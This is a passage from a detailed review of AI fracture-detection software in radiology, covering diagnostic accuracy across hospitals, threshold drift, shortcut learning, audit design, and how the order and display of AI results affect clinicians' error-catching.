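A Geneva study with an independent reference standard found much more overlap. Ferreira Branco, Botti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists*, ran BoneView on 701 foot and ankle examinations that radiologists had reported without it. Doctors at a trauma clinic followed patients with normal or unclear X-rays for up to six weeks, and 111 patients had a detailed type of CT scan. Of 319 fractures, the radiologists missed 51 and BoneView missed 82.

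The paper doesn't report how many fractures the radiologists and BoneView both missed, but a minimum can be calculated from its agreement statistic. A Cohen's kappa of 0.65, which measures agreement beyond chance, implies about 120 disagreements. The radiologists and BoneView made 215 errors between them. With no shared errors they would have disagreed 215 times, and each shared error lowers that number by two, so they shared about 48. The radiologists raised only 17 false alarms, so at least 30 of the shared errors were missed fractures, when about 13 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. In the middle of the foot, where overlapping bones hide many injuries, the published tests imply that BoneView missed eight of the ten fractures that the radiologists missed.

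On these figures, the Geneva radiologists found at most 63% of the fractures that BoneView missed and at least 91% of those it found. This is what we would expect if the fractures that are hard for the software are also hard for radiologists. The comparison with Budapest isn't exact, because the Geneva team left out displaced fractures and severe injuries, and the remaining fractures were probably harder to see. But the hip study by Salzmann and colleagues, which took its diagnoses from hospital discharge records, is consistent with this pattern. Radiologists in that study caught neither of BoneView's two outright misses.

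### How radiologists weigh AI against their own judgement

A large experiment with chest X-rays can show what radiologists do with an AI result they have definitely seen, which the Budapest audit can't. For the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read cases from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither.

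The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic program that estimates the probability of each of several chest conditions from the X-ray alone. The radiologists moved a slider to give their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main analysis were cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history, set the reference standard.

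The team used three designs to separate the effect of the AI from other influences. Most of the radiologists read 60 patients, a different 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer to the reference standard on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

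Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others, which the average does not show. Radiologists did better with AI when CheXpert gave a condition a probability near zero, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the scale. They also did better with AI when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

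log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI result) + d × log odds without AI

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI result occurs in patients with the condition as in patients without it. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, with the ratio adjusted for what that person had already seen. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI result is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the result is entirely new information, the probability should rise to 71%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 35%.

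Agarwal and colleagues call giving AI too little weight automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It wastes good advice, but it can't explain why some readings got worse. They prove that a radiologist who makes only this mistake will never do worse on average with AI than without it, because the radiologist changes their mind too rarely but always in the right direction.

The second mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow in a lung may already have raised their estimate of the probability of disease because of it. CheXpert's prediction is based on the same shadow, so a figure of only 30% may be a reason for the radiologist to be less worried, even though most patients get a lower one. When CheXpert's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence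 correctly would have lowered them. So they gave the program too little weight overall and still counted some of the evidence twice. Simply urging them to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make the second more harmful.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". They calculated who should decide each case, given CheXpert's prediction, a fee of about $10 per reading and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over up to half of the cases, reading most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction in far more cases.

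Applying this to fractures would be difficult. A hospital would have to sort X-rays by BoneView's underlying scores instead of its boxes, and UK radiation rules wouldn't allow the AI to read any cases alone. The calculation also assumes radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, but they might read differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases.

Berger and colleagues propose instead that a person and an AI judge each case independently, and that a second person breaks any tie without seeing the AI's answer. They simulated this by combining decisions people had already made, and average accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people took its advice. But the second person rejected only 47% of its wrong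 answers, compared with 80% for people who received advice, so the gain in average accuracy again came with a lower catch rate. Going by the pooled averages, adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have been about as accurate as asking the second person.

### What only the clinician knows

Clinicians can reasonably object that they have information the software lacks. Suppose BoneView marks a possible fracture in a wrist bone, and the mark has a 72% chance of being right, as in Berlin. The doctor presses on the spot and the patient feels no pain. If that is five times as common with unbroken bones as with broken ones, the chance of a fracture falls to about 34%. The doctor then has good reason to doubt the mark, but not enough to rule out a fracture.

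In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate. Among patients to whom CheXpert had given similar probabilities, the radiologists' estimates were higher for those who had the condition. Skill at reading images can also justify overruling the software. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the radiologists had no clinical information, but when most of them disagreed with the software, they were usually right.

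This complicates the Budapest results, because the radiologist who set the reference standard had no clinical information either. A doctor who rejected a mark because the patient's notes mentioned an old injury there could have been right and still been counted as missing a fracture. But symptoms can also mislead. One Budapest patient had kicked a stone, and his outer ankle was swollen and tender. BoneView marked what looked like a bone fragment there, but it was a harmless extra bone that some people have. A doctor who relied on the symptoms would have had good reason to accept the false mark.

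In February, the Budapest radiologists left 88 of BoneView's positive findings out of their reports, and 57 of those (65%) were real fractures according to the reference standard. In November, when they couldn't see BoneView's marks, 68% of the positive findings they left out were real fractures. If the radiologists had been guided by good information that BoneView lacked, most of the findings they left out in February should have been false.

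## Performance drops between hospitals and patient groups

BoneView found 93.5% of the fractures in Budapest in February 2024 but only 74% of those in the Geneva foot and ankle study. A clinician who has learned at one hospital how far to trust an X-ray the software leaves unmarked may be wrong to trust it as much at another.

### What changes from one hospital to another

The X-ray machine affects the brightness of every pixel the network analyzes. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays and found that the networks could identify the scanner model perfectly. The scanner was the greatest source of variation between the images. A fracture line that looks crisp on one machine may be fainter on another, and the network may then give it a lower score. Radiographers also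 take different views, and some fractures show on only one view.

Performance also varies with patients' bones. Growth plates accounted for more than half of RBfracture's false findings at the Leipzig children's hospital, according to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*. A hospital that treats mostly adults should therefore see fewer false alarms of this kind. At a French centre, Rayvolve detected 90.5% of fractures in children up to the age of four and 95.4% in older children. Disease can matter more than age, as it did for the children with brittle bones.

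The mix of fractures can change sensitivity even when the hospital and the machine stay the same, and fractures that doctors overlook are harder for the software as well. At a Singapore emergency department, radiologists ran RBfracture on 42 X-ray examinations that the emergency doctors had misread. The software found 15 of the 20 fractures (75%) and raised one false alarm among the 22 examinations without a fracture. Four of the five fractures it missed were at the top of the radius, by the elbow. In a separate Singapore study of cases on which the doctors and radiologists had agreed, RBfracture's sensitivity was 98.9%.

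The Singapore radiologists suggested that the software could prevent up to 75% of recalls. But their sample contained only the doctors' mistakes, so it can't show how often the software would have led a doctor to abandon a correct reading.

The software's positive results will also be wrong more often at a hospital where fewer patients have fractures, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as the table in the first section showed.

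Many studies exclude patients with casts or metal implants, so they don't measure the problems these cause for the software. In the French study in *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, Rayvolve's sensitivity was about the same with a cast (95.3%) as without one (93.9%), but its specificity was only 30.0% with a cast, compared with 89.5% without. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* reports that another children's product, SmartUrgences, had a specificity of 54.5% with a cast and 95.5% without. Most children in casts have a known fracture, so the specificities with a cast are probably based on few healthy bones. Still, a nurse who uses the software in a follow-up clinic can expect many more false positives than a colleague in the emergency department.

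Finally, hospitals and researchers disagree about what counts as a fracture. A program that doesn't mark a wrist fracture that healed ten years ago is right under one definition and wrong under another. Measured sensitivity can therefore change even when the patients, images and software stay the same.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose a developer sets a program's threshold at hospital A, where the program marks 90 of 100 fractures and clears 90 of 100 healthy bones. At hospital B, the images are slightly paler, so the program gives every X-ray a lower score. At hospital C, the images are like those at A, but the fractures are subtler, so only the fractures score lower. The program marks 78 of 100 fractures at both B and C.

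| Hospital | Area under the curve | Fractures marked | Healthy bones cleared | Fractures marked with lower threshold | Healthy bones cleared with lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 90 | 90 | n/a | n/a |
| B, all scores lower | 0.97 | 78 | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| C, fracture scores lower | 0.93 | 78 | 90 | 90 | 78 |

These figures assume that the scores follow normal curves and drop by half a standard deviation. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy bone. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups (discrimination) and doesn't depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

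Hospital B can recover all of its lost performance by lowering the threshold, but Hospital C can find 90 fractures again only by accepting 22 false alarms instead of 10. Checking specificity helps distinguish these problems before anyone changes a setting, because it rises at B and stays the same at C.

The problem at hospital B has happened with a real program. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a hip-fracture network they had trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 of the hospital's emergency X-rays, the network had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 X-rays from Stanford in California, the network's AUC was 0.980, and the drop between hospitals could easily be chance.

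But at the threshold the team had chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, while specificity rose from 99.5% to 100%. The network missed ten of the 40 Stanford fractures. To find 39 of them, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, so the network must have scored at least one fracture almost zero. At the new threshold, it raised five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips.

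Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the original threshold would make the network clinically unusable at Stanford, although the AUC alone would have suggested that it still performed well there. The new threshold would probably work less well on new patients than these figures imply, because the team chose it using the same 81 X-rays on which they measured its performance. A hospital would need one group of local patients to set the threshold and another to test it.

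### Three products on the same patients

Comparing products is easier when they analyse the same images. In *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures*, Luiken, Lemke and colleagues (2025) ran three products on X-rays of 1,037 adults at the Technical University of Munich between January and March 2025. The reference standard was the radiologists' reports, plus CT where available. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

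| Product | Fractures missed (of 307 patients) | False alarms (of 730 patients) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve | 63 | 71 | 79.5% | 90.3% | 84.9% |
| BoneView | 75 | 56 | 75.6% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| RBfracture | 120 | 47 | 60.9% | 93.6% | 77.2% |

RBfracture missed almost twice as many fractures as Rayvolve, but it also raised the fewest false alarms. It may be worse at recognising fractures, or it may have a stricter threshold. The published AUCs don't separate these explanations as they should, because each is the average of that product's sensitivity and specificity. An AUC takes that value when researchers reduce the output to "fracture" or "no fracture" before calculating it, so a badly placed threshold would lower these AUCs too.

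If the scores follow normal curves, as in the example above, a program as good as Rayvolve at separating fractures from healthy bones would find about 73% of fractures at RBfracture's specificity. By this rough estimate, the stricter threshold explains about 7 points of the 19-point gap in sensitivity, and weaker discrimination explains the other 12.

Old injuries probably lowered all three sensitivities. Although 29.6% of the patients had a fracture, only 13.7% had an acute one. For acute fractures, the products' AUCs were much closer together, between 84.8% and 87.8%. No product was more than 91% accurate on acute fractures, while a program that never marked anything would have been correct for about 86% of these patients.

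The products did much worse on complicated injuries. For multiple fractures, their AUCs ranged from 64.2% to 73.4%. For dislocations, Rayvolve scored 61.9% and BoneView 54.5%, barely better than guessing. Luiken and colleagues conclude that the products should assist radiologists and reporting radiographers, not replace them. Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that they also suggest different uses for each product, such as initial screening with Rayvolve because of its high sensitivity. That advice depends on the current thresholds, which a developer could change in the next version.

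### Learning the hospital instead of the fracture

A network can also score well for the wrong reasons. If a hospital sends its most seriously injured patients to one scanner, more of the X-rays from that scanner will show fractures, so a network in training can reduce its errors by learning to recognise the scanner. This shortcut works on other X-rays from the same hospital, including those that developers keep back for testing, but not at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

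Badgeley and colleagues set out to measure how much a hip-fracture network relied on such information. Its AUC for fractures was 0.78. A model that never saw the image did better, with an AUC of 0.89, using only details of hospital routine such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority. The team then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike:

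| Patients with and without fractures matched on | Network's AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital routine | 0.52 |

When the groups were matched on all the patient and hospital variables, the network did no better than chance. Most of its apparent skill had come from using patient characteristics and differences in how the hospital had handled the patients.

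This was a weak network, though. It was trained on shrunken images, and only 572 of the training X-rays showed a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide network, which had learned from 4,861 fractures, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer details to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result is good evidence that a fracture network needn't depend on shortcuts. The same network later lost 20 points of sensitivity at Stanford, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that a network's threshold will work at another hospital.

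Shortcuts also make it harder for a clinician to combine the software's result with other information. A doctor who knows that an elderly patient has just had a fall already suspects a fracture. If the network's score is high partly because the image looks like that of an elderly patient after a fall, the doctor counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combined the network's score with other information about the patient as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss was small on average, but the matched test suggests it would be larger among patients who all seem equally likely to have a fracture, for whom a doctor most needs help from the image.

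### Steady averages and local weak spots

Some commercial products have performed quite consistently across hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports on a study led by Huibert Ruitenbeek, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, that validated RBfracture at university hospitals in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam. Each hospital contributed 500 consecutive patients aged 21 or over. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, with no significant differences between the hospitals overall.

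Twelve clinicians, four from each hospital, also read their own hospital's cases with and without the software. They included junior and senior radiologists and emergency doctors. With the software, their sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points, while their specificity hardly changed.

Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) had described the method in an earlier conference poster. They used the developer's threshold without adjusting it for any hospital, which makes the similar results more impressive. But they left out patients with a cast or metal near the injury and X-rays with blurring or poor positioning. They also counted healing fractures but not fully healed ones. These choices and the different patients may explain much of the difference between RBfracture's results here and its 60.9% sensitivity in Munich.

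Even 500 patients per hospital are too few to rule out real differences in sensitivity. If about a third had a fracture, each hospital contributed about 165 fractures, and the six-point range in sensitivity has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Sensitivity could be the same at every hospital or differ by as much as 14 points.

One difference between the hospitals was too large to put down to chance. The software's sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. That hospital's overall average barely reflected this weakness. Other weaknesses may have gone undetected, because the poster's analysis left out knees, shoulders and hips, where at least one hospital had too few fractures to compare. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* reports the poster's AUCs as 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95.

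A larger Danish study, published by Bruun, Müller and colleagues in 2026, found a similar combination of steady average performance and weaknesses in particular groups. It tested a commercial product at seven hospitals, where 948 of 2,783 patients had a fracture. The product's sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 88%. It remained accurate in most of the separate comparisons for children, casts, metal and differences between hospitals. The clear exception was patients with old fractures, for whom specificity was only 57%. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) found that old fractures also lowered specificity on hip and pelvis X-rays.

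The Danish product also did poorly on small, irregular bones. It found 75% of fractures of the triquetrum, a small wrist bone, and none of the fractures of the medial cuneiform, a bone in the middle of the foot. The published margins of error match counts of nine out of twelve and zero out of four. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the product misses medial cuneiform fractures, but the result is a reason to look more closely at such fractures.

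Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had searched for weaknesses of this kind in the Adelaide network. It made ten errors on the 400 local X-rays, and a radiologist examined each error. Six of the 400 X-rays showed abnormal bones, caused by either Paget's disease (which disrupts bone growth) or a badly deformed hip, and the network was wrong on three of them. It also missed an obviously displaced fracture that a human would consider easy. The team couldn't test the network on hips with metal implants because it had excluded those images, which made up 18,981 of the hospital's 69,344 hip images (27%).

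### Neck fractures and a moving target

Neck CT scans show especially clearly why old fractures matter. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Voter, Larson and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial program from Aidoc on 1,904 emergency scans. The program found only 67 of 122 fractures (54.9%) and raised 106 false alarms, so 61% of its positive results were wrong.

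The team looked for the cause and found no significant link with the scanner model, the imaging location or the reason for the scan. According to AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, sensitivity varied with the patient's age and the type of fracture. The misses included a disproportionate share of old fractures and of breaks in the main body of the vertebra and in osteophytes, the bony spurs that grow on ageing joints.

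The published totals show that the program would have added little to the neuroradiologist's reading. The two disagreed on 8.5% of scans, or about 162, and the program was wrong on 161 of them. It can therefore have found at most about one fracture that the neuroradiologist had missed. But reviewers re-examined only the scans on which the two disagreed, so the study couldn't count fractures that both missed.

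Later results look much better. An abstract from the *2024 ARRS Annual Meeting* reports that Aidoc's program found 90 of 108 neck fractures (83.3%), with 28 false alarms. A summary by Aidoc, apparently of the same study, gives 96 of 108 (88.9%) and 22 false alarms. The program may have improved, but the later study also counted only acute fractures, so leaving an old fracture unmarked was now scored as correct instead of as a miss.

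The same applies to the rival program that Sung and colleagues tested, which found 90.3% of acute neck fractures. Its performance didn't differ significantly between three sources of scans, three age groups or five scanner manufacturers. The team classed old fractures as negative and excluded patients with metal in the neck. *Artificial intelligence in spinal fracture imaging* attributes much of the variation between neck-fracture studies to which patients they included and excluded, not only to differences between programs.

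Even so, programs generally seem to do worse outside the hospital where they were developed. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 44 studies of CT programs. Sensitivity averaged 94% when developers tested a program on their own hospital's scans and 85% on outside scans, while specificity was 91% and 92%. If a misplaced threshold had caused the drop in sensitivity, specificity would usually have risen by more than one percentage point, so the pattern looks more like hospital C than hospital B. This is only suggestive, because the two averages come from different programs and patients, and their margins of error overlap.

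### Would a reviewer notice?

A fall in sensitivity can make software look better to the people using it. At Stanford, every hip that the Adelaide network classified as fractured was fractured, but the network missed a quarter of the fractures. A clinician working with it would have seen no false alarms and could reasonably have decided that it was excellent.

Large failures are easier to spot, and participants in the online experiment by Rainey and colleagues lost some of their trust in AI after using a program that was right only 57% of the time. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% is much harder to notice. Suppose a nurse practitioner reads 20 X-rays in a shift, and three show a fracture. The software has a 73% chance of catching all three if its sensitivity is 90% and a 51% chance if it is 80%, so the nurse can learn almost nothing from a shift without misses. Over ten such shifts,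 the nurse would expect three misses from the better software and six from the worse, but the worse software would still have about a 12% chance of missing three or fewer.

That assumes the nurse learns of every miss. The nurse immediately notices only the misses he or she catches. The others emerge when a specialist's report arrives, perhaps weeks later and on a colleague's desk. If the extra misses are subtle, the nurse will overlook most of them too. Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 fractures at one hospital and the nurse catches five. At another hospital it misses 20 of 100, but the additional 10 are faint cracks and the nurse catches only two of those. The nurse sees seven misses instead of five, which hardly seems alarming, but the number the nurse overlooks rises from five to 13.

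An audit needs enough fractures with known outcomes to rule out bad luck. If *p₀* is the sensitivity that a hospital expects and *p₁* is the lower value that it wants to detect, the approximate number of fractures is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly declaring a change to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the formula gives (0.588 + 0.336)² ÷ 0.01, or about 86 fractures. The audit would expect about nine misses if the software detects the promised 90% of fractures and 17 if it detects 80%.

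The number of cases needed depends on what the hospital wants to establish. It needs more cases to show that sensitivity is above 80%, when it is really 90%, than to show that it has fallen below 90%. Comparing two periods requires even more, because chance affects both measurements. The last two columns use the share of patients with a fracture in the seven Danish hospitals and the share with an acute fracture in Munich.

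| Question | Fractures needed | Patients needed if 34% have a fracture | Patients needed if 13.7% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitivity below the promised 90%? (It is really 80%.) | 86 | about 250 | about 630 |
| Is sensitivity above 80%? (It is really 90%.) | 108 | about 320 | about 790 |
| Has sensitivity fallen from 90% to 80% between two periods? | 199 in each | about 580 in each | about 1,450 in each |

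Sung and colleagues planned to include at least 137 fractures to show that sensitivity was above 80%. The sample-size formula gives the same number for a program with a true sensitivity of 90% if the required statistical power is 90% instead of 80%.

The nurse who sees three fractures per shift would need 29 shifts to reach 86, and would have to find out the true diagnosis each time. A department with ten such clinicians could reach the same number in three days if they all worked every day. The department can detect the drop by pooling their cases, provided somebody records them.

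### What a local audit has to record

A count of missed fractures would tell a hospital that something was wrong but not what to do about it. To separate the causes described above, the audit needs more detail about each patient, image and decision:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and date | An update can change performance partway through the audit |
| Every consecutive patient, including X-rays that the software rejected | Leaving out difficult images flatters the software |
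| Age, body part, views and scanner | A good average can hide a weakness such as the one in wrists and hands |
| Casts, implants, old fractures and bone disease | Many published studies exclude these patients |
| The marks on the screen and, if the supplier provides it, the underlying score | Only the scores can show whether a new threshold would help |
| The reader's diagnosis before and after seeing the result, and whether the reader opened it | These give the catch rate and the number of harmful switches |
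| The final diagnosis, how specialists reached it and whether they saw the AI result | A shared mistake otherwise counts as a correct answer |

Hospitals can't assume that a software update leaves accuracy unchanged, so *AI in diagnostic radiology* (2026) compared two versions of one fracture product on hand and ankle X-rays. An audit that mixes the two versions could hide a drop in the newer one's accuracy.

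Establishing the final diagnosis is expensive, so hospitals are tempted to recheck only the cases on which the software and the clinician disagree, as Voter and colleagues did. This leaves out fractures that both missed. A less expensive option than rechecking everything is to have a specialist read a random sample of the X-rays that both called clear, without seeing either result, and estimate from that sample how many fractures were missed in the rest.

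An audit of 86 fractures is too small to judge the AI's performance in individual patient groups. It might include 25 wrist fractures and one patient with Paget's disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that an audit can still be useful with so few cases, since theirs aimed to discover possible failures and not to prove how common they were. That is reasonable as long as the hospital responds to a cluster of errors by collecting more cases. The network's three errors in six abnormal hips, for example, are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

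*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking errors for common features, testing subgroups and deliberately trying difficult inputs. It also recommends that users and developers share responsibility for the audit. This makes sense for fracture software because the hospital can find out which patients had a fracture, while the developer has the scores and can change the threshold.

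## How the order and display of AI results affect checking

A hospital may be able to decide when clinicians see the results of fracture-detection software, how the results are displayed and whether they stay on file, but it can't rebuild the software's neural network. These choices can change how many of the software's errors clinicians catch, even if the software makes the same errors.

### Reading first or seeing both together

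Most of the fracture studies described so far used only one order, so comparing their catch rates would mix the effect of the order with differences in readers, software and cases. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two orders directly. It gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 abnormalities each X-ray showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI results together with the image. The other eight had to record provisional answers before they could reveal the AI results, and could then revise their answers.

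For the abnormalities that radiologists seldom dispute, the team reported accuracy separately for right and wrong AI results. Each answer was either "present" or "absent", so accuracy on the wrong results is the catch rate:

| | Seeing both together | Reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI results accepted | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong AI results corrected | 62% | 66% |
| – false alarms rejected | 59% | 64% |
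| – missed abnormalities found | 73% | 75% |

The catch rate was four points higher among those who read first, but with so few people the margin of error is about nine points either way. Those who read first also accepted slightly fewer correct results. Their d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 2.0, against 2.1 for the other group. Reading first seems to have made people less willing to accept the AI's results without making them better at telling when it was right. On these figures, reading first would improve average accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of findings.

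Clinicians who read the images before seeing the AI's result hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers and kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a drawback, because disagreement between a competent reader and a good program is a strong sign that a case needs another look.

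The order mattered less for life-threatening abnormalities. When the AI flagged an abnormality that wasn't urgent, 76% of radiologists who saw the image and the AI's result together reported it, compared with 65% of those who read the image first. For life-threatening abnormalities, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the life-threatening ones. If so, the order may matter more for minor fractures than for serious ones.

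### Showing the result only for some cases

Another option is to hide the AI result unless it contradicts the reader. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people judging whether photographs showed the same person. When the AI was wrong, 74% of first answers were right and triggered a warning that the AI disagreed. People kept 84% of those answers, so they caught about 62% of the AI's errors. In the other 26% of cases, the person had made the same mistake as the AI and saw no warning. When the AI correctly contradicted them, people kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice every time.

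A hospital could narrow the rule further and show the result only when the software has marked a fracture that the clinician hasn't reported. A nurse who had found a fracture that the software missed would then never see the "negative" result, and so couldn't drop a correct diagnosis because of it. The radiologists in the brittle-bone study might have withdrawn fewer correct findings under this rule. But clinicians would lose the software's help in ruling out fractures, which was the larger part of the benefit in FRACT-AI. They might also search less carefully if they expected the software to warn them about anything they missed.

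If clinicians saw only the X-rays that the software had marked, they would catch none of its misses, however skilled they were. The Berlin residents, by contrast, would probably have found about three-quarters of BoneView's misses by themselves.

### Labels, boxes and the patient's file

Some fracture software displays a message when it finds nothing. A British study protocol on ISRCTN describes a program that writes this result on a second image. A reader may find a written "no abnormality" more persuasive than an image with no box on it.

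*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much harm such a label can do. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided who needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image carried the label "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from a new AI program, but the researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In two of these sessions, the researchers said the results would be saved in the patient's file, and in the other they said the results would be deleted. In the last session, "abnormal" images also had a box around the suspicious area. The team left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the story.

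| Display | Cancers labelled "normal" that radiologists still caught | Healthy patients labelled "abnormal" that radiologists still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, same X-rays | 97% | 49% |
| Label, saved | 67% | 14% |
| Label, deleted | 73% | 20% |
| Label and box, saved | 79% | 20% |

The wrong labels caused far more errors than any change of display prevented. Radiologists rejected significantly more false alarms when the result was deleted, though the difference was only about two of 40 readings. The difference for missed cancers could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are reluctant to leave a record of disagreeing with the AI. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital. But a hospital that deletes the results can't later calculate how many AI errors its staff caught. It could store them in an audit log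 outside the patient's file, although clinicians may see that as a record too.

The apparent benefit of boxes is harder to explain. The researchers drew boxes only on images labelled "abnormal", so the four missed cancers looked the same with or without them. The team suggests that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The 12-point difference is also only two or three readings out of 20.

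### Confidence figures and cut-offs

Showing the AI's confidence should help readers catch errors if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong. RBfracture's question marks worked this way in Leipzig, but the percentages in the online experiment by Rainey and colleagues gave little warning of errors.

Readers may also pay more attention to a label than to the number behind it. In the veterinary experiment, everyone could eventually see the AI's confidence, and a red triangle appeared beside any finding that scored at least 60%. Among people who saw the AI from the start, 48% reported findings that scored just above the cut-off (60% to 65%), but only 20% reported those just below it (55% to 59%). Among people who read the images before seeing the AI, the figures were 40% and 25%. Findings just above the cut-off may have been a little easier to see, but that would have affected both groups.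 BoneView's boxes could have a similar effect on fractures that score close to its cut-offs.

What clinicians hear about a program's overall accuracy may also affect how they check its results. In a randomised experiment at a Swiss regional hospital, published in 2024, 22 residents worked through 20 realistic wrist cases, ten of them with a fracture of the distal radius, the wrist end of the larger forearm bone. They had the patient's history, the examination findings and two X-ray views, and were asked to imagine working alone on a night shift. The researchers told one group that they had support from an AI tool with a diagnostic accuracy of 98.5%, and showed them a box around each fracture.

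The residents with AI settled on a diagnosis without further help in 75% of cases, compared with 52% for those without it. They ordered CT scans half as often (14% versus 28%) and felt less stressed. Their sensitivity was 100% instead of 96%, and their specificity was 99% instead of 93%, though both differences could be due to chance. They were slightly more experienced than the other group.

The AI was right on all 20 cases, so the drop in CT scans is difficult to judge. Skipping a scan saves time and avoids radiation when the AI is right, but a resident on a night shift would discover an error by ordering a scan or calling a senior doctor. A program with 98.5% accuracy has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 cases. The experiment doesn't show whether residents who had heard the 98.5% figure would have ordered a scan for a patient the AI got wrong.

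### Do explanations expose errors?

Explaining the software's results can help clinicians catch more errors only if checking the explanation is easier than reading the image. A box around a supposed fracture meets this condition. An explanation of a "negative" result can't, because it would have to show that the edge of every bone was intact, and checking that would mean reading the whole X-ray.

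To help people check a result, an explanation must also look worse when the result is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong AI advice, while explanations full of mistakes made them perform worse when the advice was right.

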